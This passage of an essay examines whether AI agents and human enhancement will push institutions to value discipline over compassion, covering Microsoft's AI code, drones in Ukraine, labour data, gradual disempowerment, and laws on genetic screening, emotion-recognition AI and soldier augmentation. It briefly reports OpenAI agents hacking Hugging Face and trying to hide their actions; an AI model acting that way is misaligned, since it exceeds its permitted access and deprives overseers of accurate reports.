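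This is closer to Weber's rule-bound official than to Caplan's humble workaholic, because the model must leave a task unfinished rather than break a rule. Microsoft also asserts that its models are not conscious, so it sees no moral objection to making them subordinate. A company that wanted the same from its staff would have to deal with resignations, unions and courts.

NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft has not trained its current models on its AI code, and calls the code a "north star" and not a guarantee of how models behave. Existing agents can be tireless without being obedient. Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026, and at times tried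 to hide what they had done. Disobedient agents create work for the people who watch them. OpenAI's recorded work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the hack.

Perfect obedience would also be dangerous in an army. A machine that carried out every order could replace the soldiers who obeyed Calley at My Lai, but it could not intervene to stop the killing, as Thompson did. Microsoft's draft deals with part of this problem. Its rules override the operator's instructions and forbid help with persecution or mass surveillance of civilians. But Microsoft acknowledges that some national security organisations may need capabilities that the ordinary settings don't allow, so the customers with the most power to do harm may get models that refuse less.

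### Drones and soldiers

The war in Ukraine is the best test of whether machines reduce an army's need for soldiers. In 2025 Ukrainian officials estimated that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported attacking Russian positions near Lyptsi using only ground robots and small flying drones. Yet earlier that year Ukraine had lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 because it was short of troops. The army still needed infantry to hold trenches, and people still steered most of the drones.

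Ukraine also gives drone units points for strikes they can prove on video, and the units exchange these points for equipment. Harari's argument implies that armies would keep this kind of count. But in 2025 a unit earned several times as many points for helping to capture a Russian soldier alive as for killing one. The army rewarded mercy because Ukraine could exchange prisoners, rather than out of compassion.

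Drone operators seem to suffer the strain of combat even though they are far from it. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared US Air Force drone pilots with pilots of crewed aircraft, and found that mental health problems were about equally common in both groups once they allowed for differences such as age and experience. An air force therefore still has a reason to look for operators who aren't troubled by killing, though it needs fewer of them than it would need riflemen.

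### If sensitivity becomes more valuable

If machines do the work that requires discipline, employers may want people mainly for their care, taste and judgement. Pay for social skills was already rising before AI agents became useful, but recent job figures only partly support this hope.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) studied American payroll records up to the middle of that year. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while the number of young home health aides had kept growing. That fits the hopeful view. However, the most exposed occupations included customer service as well as programming, so AI was also competing with workers who are paid to sound patient and friendly.

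Demand for care work, which requires compassion, is also growing, but the work is still not well paid. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of home health and personal care aides to rise by 17% between 2024 and 2034, mostly because the population is ageing. Their median pay in 2024 was $34,900 a year, compared with $49,500 for all occupations. Many of their clients are poor and depend on public programmes that pay low rates.

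People's advantage over machines in judging ideas may be temporary. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers think agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Researchers who worked on the main training of a model released in September 2026 credited people with all the central ideas. For the next model, released in November, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with an agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead at this for long.

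Agents also don't take over the impersonal work first. TechRadar reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Communication here means reporting findings, not comforting people, but it still involves thinking about a reader.

Agents can also remove occasions for kindness that nobody counted as part of the job. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*, OpenAI's researchers used to ask colleagues for help on an internal channel, but traffic there has fallen, and one team has closed the sessions where its members helped others in person. The researchers probably get answers faster, but they get less practice at being patient with a confused colleague.

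### If organisations stop needing people

A darker possibility is that organisations stop maintaining any human trait, including discipline. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

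AI could make governments less dependent on workers' taxes and employers less dependent on their labour. A government that lives on taxes from wages loses revenue if its workers are ill or badly taught. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies' profits, it could neglect schools and clinics without losing much money. Strikers would lose their leverage too, since their employer could run more software. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, even if no machine seizes power, because a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Firms that insist on keeping people in charge would lose to firms that don't.

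Even before the machines are ready, firms and individuals could stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". An agency that expects robots to visit patients in five years has little reason to fund a three-year nursing course. By not funding it, the agency would neglect its future nurses' punctuality as much as their kindness. If AI does replace workers, the milder outcome is that people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

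In the Davos speech where he warned about disciplined humans, Harari also predicted a "useless class" of people who matter to their friends and families but not to the economic and political system. In *Homo Deus* he argued that industrial states had built mass schooling and healthcare partly because they needed millions of fit soldiers and workers. The speech's two warnings conflict if they are about the same people, since an organisation that has no use for someone will not pay to make her more disciplined. Harari avoided this conflict in *Homo Deus* by expecting that the system would still need a small upgraded elite. The "race of humans" would then be only that elite, and everyone else would be left as they were.

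People without work would not necessarily become less compassionate. Christopher Boyce and colleagues (2015) reported that Germans who lost their jobs and stayed unemployed generally became less agreeable, conscientious and open over several years. But Timo Gnambs and Barbara Stiglbauer (2019) repeated the analysis with other German data and found no such changes. Free time does not automatically lead to art or reflection. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that workers who lost their jobs when the factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed during the Depression borrowed fewer library books than before. But these workers were also very poor, which a generous basic income would change.

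Oil states are a partial test of the claim that governments look after people because they need them, since a ruler with oil money depends less on taxpayers. Michael Ross (2001) found that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that becoming more dependent on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has stayed one. Institutions can therefore outlast the need that helped create them, at least for some decades. But even oil states need human soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a state with obedient machines might not need them.

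Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main driver of events and people as almost passive. In their account, each change reinforces the next and nothing counteracts them. Jedlička expects conflict, and thinks it may start early, because people act on what they believe is coming. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who expect AI to make them useless may organise against it while employers still need them.

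Kulveit and colleagues' partial answer is that companies enriched by AI could use their money to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička's objection suggests that people are less likely to lose power smoothly, but it doesn't show that their resistance would succeed.

### Who would still be under pressure

Even in a heavily automated organisation, some people would have to command machines, work at their pace or answer for what they do.

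Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day in October, and that two-thirds ran four or more agents at once at busy times. An employer has a strong reason to choose carefully who directs this much work. If a researcher directs $600,000 of computing a year, using it 1% better is worth $6,000, so even expensive screening or enhancement may pay for itself. The employer would want stamina and judgement more than obedience. But someone who directs software has fewer human subordinates to object to a cruel plan, so her own compassion matters more than that of a manager with a human staff.

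People who work at a machine's pace, such as Amazon's timed packers, come closest to the workers Harari worried about. The pressure on them is mostly to adapt. A company has little reason to spend years altering packers it hopes to replace with robots, though it may push them hard in the meantime.

Someone also has to take responsibility when a machine does harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) used "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Her job required the discipline to keep watching a machine that usually needed no help, which people are bad at.

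Armies may still want people who will approve a machine's decisions quickly and without hesitation. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers had used a system called Lavender to mark men in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli army denied that it relied on the system in this way and said that analysts had to verify every target independently. If the officer's account is accurate, the army kept a human in the process but gave him no time for doubts, and an officer who stopped to ask about a man's children would have fallen behind.

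## Laws and norms against selecting or altering people

The laws of war require officers to take feasible precautions to verify a target, but set no minimum time for doing so. Other laws restrict how organisations may choose or change the people who work for them. The premise that nothing offsets the pressure on people's characters is false where those laws work.

### Choosing workers by their genes

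The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) forbids employers with at least 15 staff from using genetic information in hiring, dismissal or promotion decisions. They also may not ask for it, with a few exceptions such as voluntary wellness programmes. The law also covers family medical history and genetic information about an employee's IVF embryos, so a company that paid for embryo screening could not use the scores in employment decisions about the parents.

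Workers and regulators have enforced the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in cases where the employer was not trying to select for temperament. In 2015 a jury in Atlanta awarded about $2.2 million to two warehouse workers whose employer had taken cheek swabs to find out who was leaving faeces in the building, though a legal cap reduced the sum. In 2023 the retailer Dollar General paid $1 million to settle a federal case over asking applicants about their family medical histories.

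An employer who wants conscientious clerks can legally give applicants a personality questionnaire, which is easier than genetic testing. Questionnaires predict job performance only weakly, but they still do better than today's genetic scores for personality, which GINA bars employers from using.

It also doesn't protect people in uniform, although it covers the armed forces' civilian staff. The US Army could in principle add a genetic score to its personality test, and for now the low accuracy of such scores is a better safeguard against this than the law.

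### Altering and selecting embryos

Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty on medicine and human rights, allows changes to a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to alter the genes of descendants. An army in a country bound by the treaty could not edit a healthy soldier's genes so that he needed less sleep. The convention lets governments limit some of its protections for public safety, but not Article 13, and it makes no exception for armies.

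The treaty's weakness is that many countries have not ratified it. About 30 have, including France, but Britain, Germany, the United States and China have not. Its wording may also leave gaps. American defence researchers have looked for ways to change how genes operate without permanently altering DNA, and lawyers could argue that this does not modify the genome.

Nobody can sue a government under the convention. The European Court of Human Rights may only give advice on what the convention means, and it declined the first request in 2021. Enforcement depends on national law, as it does in countries outside the treaty. In 2019 a Chinese court sent the scientist He Jiankui to prison for three years for editing embryos that became twin girls. But he had announced the births himself, which a military laboratory would be less likely to do.

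Choosing an embryo by its score changes no genes, so Article 13 doesn't apply. Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits "eugenic practices, in particular those aiming at the selection of persons". The Charter's official explanation mentions organised programmes involving campaigns for sterilisation, forced pregnancy or compulsory ethnic marriage. The ban might have covered Singapore's payments for sterilisation, but it probably wouldn't cover a couple choosing among five embryos. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states only when they apply EU law. No EU court appears to have decided a case on the eugenics clause.

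National rules on fertility clinics are stricter, but patients can get around them. British clinics may screen embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some British patients were using data protection law to get their embryos' raw genetic data, then sending it to the American company Herasight for scores on traits such as IQ.

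### Machines that read feelings and rank staff

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in job interviews. The ban applies to public and private employers and to the companies that sell them the systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers were worried about employers' power over staff and about how unreliable the technology is.

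The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work applies only to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. An employer may still use AI to infer emotions from the words of a written message. It may also use a system that detects tiredness in a driver, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. Systems for medical or safety purposes are exempt too, but under the European Commission's guidelines this exemption does not cover general monitoring for stress or burnout.

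A bank therefore could not use software to judge from a call agent's voice whether she is bored, but it could score a transcript for sympathetic phrases. In 2022, before the Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken privacy law by using AI to detect emotions in voice recordings, and ordered it to stop. Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software, knew of no public enforcement of the Act's bans by mid-2026.

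The ban spares workers from having to act cheerful for a machine. But employers can still count calls per hour, and a bank that can no longer measure tone may rely more on that count. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the bank should respond by rewarding speed less. If it doesn't, the ban could leave its agents with less reason to be kind.

For AI that ranks applicants or scores workers, the Act imposes duties instead of a ban. Companies will have to manage the system's risks, keep records, let people oversee it and tell workers about it. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples of what counts:

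- a scheduler that gives better shifts to punctual workers and fewer to those who decline shifts;
- a law firm's system that allocates cases by billed hours and how quickly lawyers answer emails;
- a tutoring platform that suspends teachers whose scores stay below four out of five for three weeks.

Each of these systems rewards something countable, and a company that met all its legal duties could keep using them. The law is meant to make such systems safer and fairer, but employers still decide which qualities to reward.

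The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, delayed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Many of the technical standards companies need are still unfinished, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A system on the market before the duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer that buys a ranking tool in 2027 might therefore use it for years without meeting the duties.

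The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs it, according to Verfassungsblog, a legal website. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* reproduces the official reasons, which include member states' own responsibility for national security and the role of international law in governing defence. An army could therefore film its recruits' faces during an interrogation exercise and reject those whom software rated too distressed, which a bank could not do to its trainees.

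### A global text on brain technology

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology, meaning devices that measure or influence the nervous system. It would apply to Harari's attention helmet. Smedley (2025) reports that the recommendation warns against using such devices to monitor or profile employees. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) lists coercion and military use among the risks it is concerned about.

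But the recommendation is not legally binding, as the law firm blog Inside Privacy points out, so a government that ignored it would face only criticism. The United States, whose defence department funds much of the military research on brain stimulation, has also given notice that it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

### France's opinion on enhanced soldiers

The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) is the fullest official attempt to protect soldiers' judgement from enhancement. The government published it that December, according to IRSEM (2021), a research institute attached to the armed forces ministry.

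The committee uses "augmentation" for anything that crosses the "body barrier" to increase a soldier's abilities or protect his health. That includes pills, implants, surgery and vaccines, but not an exoskeleton worn over a uniform. The term also excludes training and the "hardening" of soldiers. The opinion would therefore not cover drill or the pop-up targets that taught American recruits to fire by reflex, although these have probably changed soldiers' conduct more than any drug.

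The committee accepts augmentation in principle and wants research to remain open, so that France doesn't fall behind. French forces already used substances against fatigue, stress and pain. Looking about ten years ahead, the committee considered but did not recommend surgery to let people hear very high or low sounds, implants that release a calming drug, implants that control a weapon, and deep brain stimulation.

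Under its conditions, commanders should compare each augmentation with alternatives, such as night-vision binoculars instead of eye surgery. Military doctors should monitor its effects, and designers should always seek to make it reversible. The army should not normally use it to justify longer duty or less rest.

Six kinds of augmentation are unacceptable to the committee whatever their military value:

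- those likely to weaken a soldier's control over force, make him less humane or violate human dignity;
- cognitive augmentations that affect his free will in deciding whether to fire;
- those that could lead him to break military discipline;
- genetic or eugenic practices;
- those that endanger his place in society or his return to civilian life;
- those whose effects nobody has researched.

The committee's example of the first of these is a substance that stops a soldier feeling "fear, compassion or doubt". It fears that such a drug could make him "a mere technician of death", unable to judge whether an order was lawful or whether he was using too much force. This is close to Harari's warning, and it is unusual for an official document to name compassion as worth protecting.

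The committee values compassion here mainly because it helps soldiers fight lawfully. Its rule on discipline would also exclude a drug that made a soldier so compassionate that he refused lawful orders.

The line is also hard to apply. The committee counts preventing post-traumatic stress as a possible purpose of augmentation, but if a drug such as propranolol prevented it, the drug might also dull guilt, which the committee would reject. The committee offers no test for telling these effects apart.

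Its two invented examples about civilian life are more straightforward. In one, a soldier has a weapon in place of an amputated arm and can't remove it. In the other, a soldier comes home and can't bear to be without the abilities he had on operations. The rule covers civilian life "in all its aspects", so it should also exclude a treatment that left a man unable to feel for his children. Army doctors would have to ask his family, as well as examine him, to detect that effect.

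The opinion only advises the government. IFLScience reported that Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said France was not developing invasive augmentations but did not rule them out for the future. She added that the opinion "isn't set in stone".

### NATO and shared red lines

NATO's principles for biotechnology and human enhancement, published in 2024, are stricter on consent than the French opinion but less strict on genetics.

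| | French committee | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | No cognitive augmentation that affects free will in firing | People keep their judgement and freedom of conscience |
| Consent | Normally required, but commanders may override it | Always explicit and informed |
| Genetic enhancement | Never acceptable | Heritability matters, but is not a clear dividing line |
| Reversibility | Always to be sought | Matters, but is not a clear dividing line |
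| Civilian life | No augmentation that endangers it | Allies should identify and reduce the risks |

Freedom of conscience is a broader protection than free will in deciding whether to fire a weapon, because it also covers a supply officer who never fires one. But NATO leaves it to its members to apply the principles, and its published strategy sets no penalty for breaking them.

The American commission that warned of Chinese "super-soldiers" in 2025 also recommended that the Pentagon define ethical principles for military biotechnology. Allies who wanted common red lines could probably agree most easily on a ban on drugs that dull conscience, since both texts already lean towards one. Agreeing on rules about consent would be harder, because both France and the United States compel soldiers to accept some medical treatment. Allied pilots fly on the same missions, so a French pilot who refused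 a stimulant might fly beside an American whose commander could ground him for refusing.

### Consent under orders

Soldiers have gone to court over far smaller intrusions than an implant. The US armed forces take a DNA sample from every member to identify remains. In 1995 two Marines, John Mayfield and Joseph Vlacovsky, refused to give samples because they feared their DNA might be used for other purposes. A court martial convicted them of disobeying an order, reprimanded them and restricted them to base for a week.

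The Pentagon made the anthrax vaccine compulsory in 1998, and several hundred service members refused it. Some of them lost rank or their careers. American law requires consent for a drug that regulators have not approved for the purpose, unless the president waives the requirement. In 2004 a federal judge stopped compulsory vaccination because regulators had not properly approved the vaccine against inhaled anthrax. They approved it for that use the next year, which ended soldiers' right to refuse it, and the Pentagon later made it compulsory again for some troops.

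The US armed forces discharged over 8,000 people for refusing the Covid-19 vaccine before the requirement ended in January 2023. Vaccines are easier to justify than enhancement because they prevent disease, but service members would have the same duty to obey an order to take a drug that sharpened attention.

The French committee bases a soldier's right to refuse a drug or vaccine mainly on military need. Soldiers must accept vaccines and malaria pills, because an epidemic could disable a unit. They may refuse pills that keep them alert, because many soldiers manage without them. The committee cites a finding that 37% of French air force pilots in the 2011 Libya campaign did not take slow-release caffeine, although they flew at night. By this reasoning, a soldier's right to refuse weakens as the enhancement becomes more useful, which is also when commanders will press hardest for it.

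The committee warns that even soldiers who are allowed to refuse augmentation may face "implicit coercion" from teammates who see an unenhanced soldier as a danger. To prevent rifts, it recommends that soldiers with similar duties generally receive the same augmentation unless they are medically unsuited to it. But that puts more pressure on a healthy soldier who doesn't want it, because his refusal disrupts the whole group.

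An employee can resign, which a soldier usually can't do without committing a crime. But most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid, and no federal law specifically protects a worker who declines a pill to help her concentrate. An insurer might not need to order its clerks to take one. If half of them took it and handled 15% more claims, the others would fall in the performance rankings, and a consent form would do little to protect them. European data protection authorities recognise that an employee may fear the consequences of refusing her employer, so they rarely accept her consent to the use of her data as freely given.

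### Protecting a conscience

Some laws protect people who act on their conscience. In 2003 Florian Pfaff, a major in the German army, refused to work on military software because he believed it would support the invasion of Iraq. A military court demoted him, but in 2005 Germany's highest administrative court overturned the decision and held that freedom of conscience protected his refusal. Many countries also exempt conscientious objectors from conscription.

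These rules let a person with strong scruples stay in an organisation or keep out of it, but they don't stop a recruiter from passing over the next man like Pfaff. Discrimination laws in most democracies cover characteristics such as sex, race, disability and religion, but not personality. An employer who turned down a nurse because she was a Buddhist would usually break the law, but one who turned her down because she was too soft-hearted to keep visits short usually wouldn't. So of the qualities Harari mentions, spirituality has some legal protection, at least when it is religious, while compassion and artistic sensitivity have almost none.

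It would be hard to write a law that stopped employers from favouring efficient, disciplined applicants over compassionate ones, because a court would need proof that an applicant was compassionate and that the employer had held it against her. Lawmakers can more easily protect the conditions in which people act kindly, such as rest breaks or limits on how fast an employer may make them work.

### Can rivals keep a shared ban?

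A country that keeps such rules may fear an enemy that doesn't, which is why Harari called for global agreement. Sport has been banning enhancement among rivals for longer than any other field. If every sprinter took the same drug, they would finish in much the same order, but all would face the health risks. A ban would leave them better off, but each could still gain by being the only one to break it.

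The World Anti-Doping Agency, which governments and sports bodies founded in 1999, coordinates the ban on doping. Athletes are responsible for any forbidden substance in their bodies, whether or not they meant to take it. Top athletes must tell testers where to find them for one hour every day, and three failures in a year can lead to a suspension of up to two years. Deliberate doping usually leads to a four-year suspension. Laboratories can keep samples for ten years and retest them as methods improve. Retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics exposed more than 100 athletes.

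A ban deters an athlete who thinks only of her own interests if:

chance of getting caught × cost of the penalty > gain from doping

If a drug would earn a runner €100,000 and a ban would cost her €500,000, her chance of getting caught has to be above one in five to deter her. Testing may catch far fewer dopers than that. About 1% of samples test positive in a typical year, but Rolf Ulrich and colleagues (2018), using a survey method that hid individual answers, estimated that about 44% of athletes at the 2011 world athletics championships had doped in the previous year. Other researchers think careless answers inflated that figure, but even if the true figure were half that, most dopers would have escaped detection.

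States are harder to police than athletes. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials passed dirty urine samples through a hole in the laboratory wall at night and replaced them with clean ones. The laboratory was internationally accredited, as East Germany's had been. Outsiders learned of the scheme because the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, fled to the United States and described it to journalists. Enforcing the ban on doping in sport has therefore required surprise tests, stored evidence, laboratories beyond a government's control and people willing to inform on their own side.

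Armies would accept few of these. No air force will tell a rival's inspectors where to find its pilots for an hour each day. Nobody can bar an army from a war for cheating, as sports officials can bar a team from the Olympics. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme after signing it. Testers can look for a drug or an edited gene, but they could not tell from a sample whether an army had picked recruits who felt little guilt or had trained recruits to ignore it.

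However, countries need less verification when breaking a ban brings little benefit. Stimulants can keep a pilot awake, so a government might worry about a rival that used them. But no one has shown that soldiers without compassion win more wars, and such soldiers may commit crimes that turn a population against their army. A government that saw no advantage in such soldiers could ban conscience-dulling drugs without waiting for its rivals to do the same. If its generals came to see an advantage, the ban would probably last only as long as voters and courts could find out what the army was doing.
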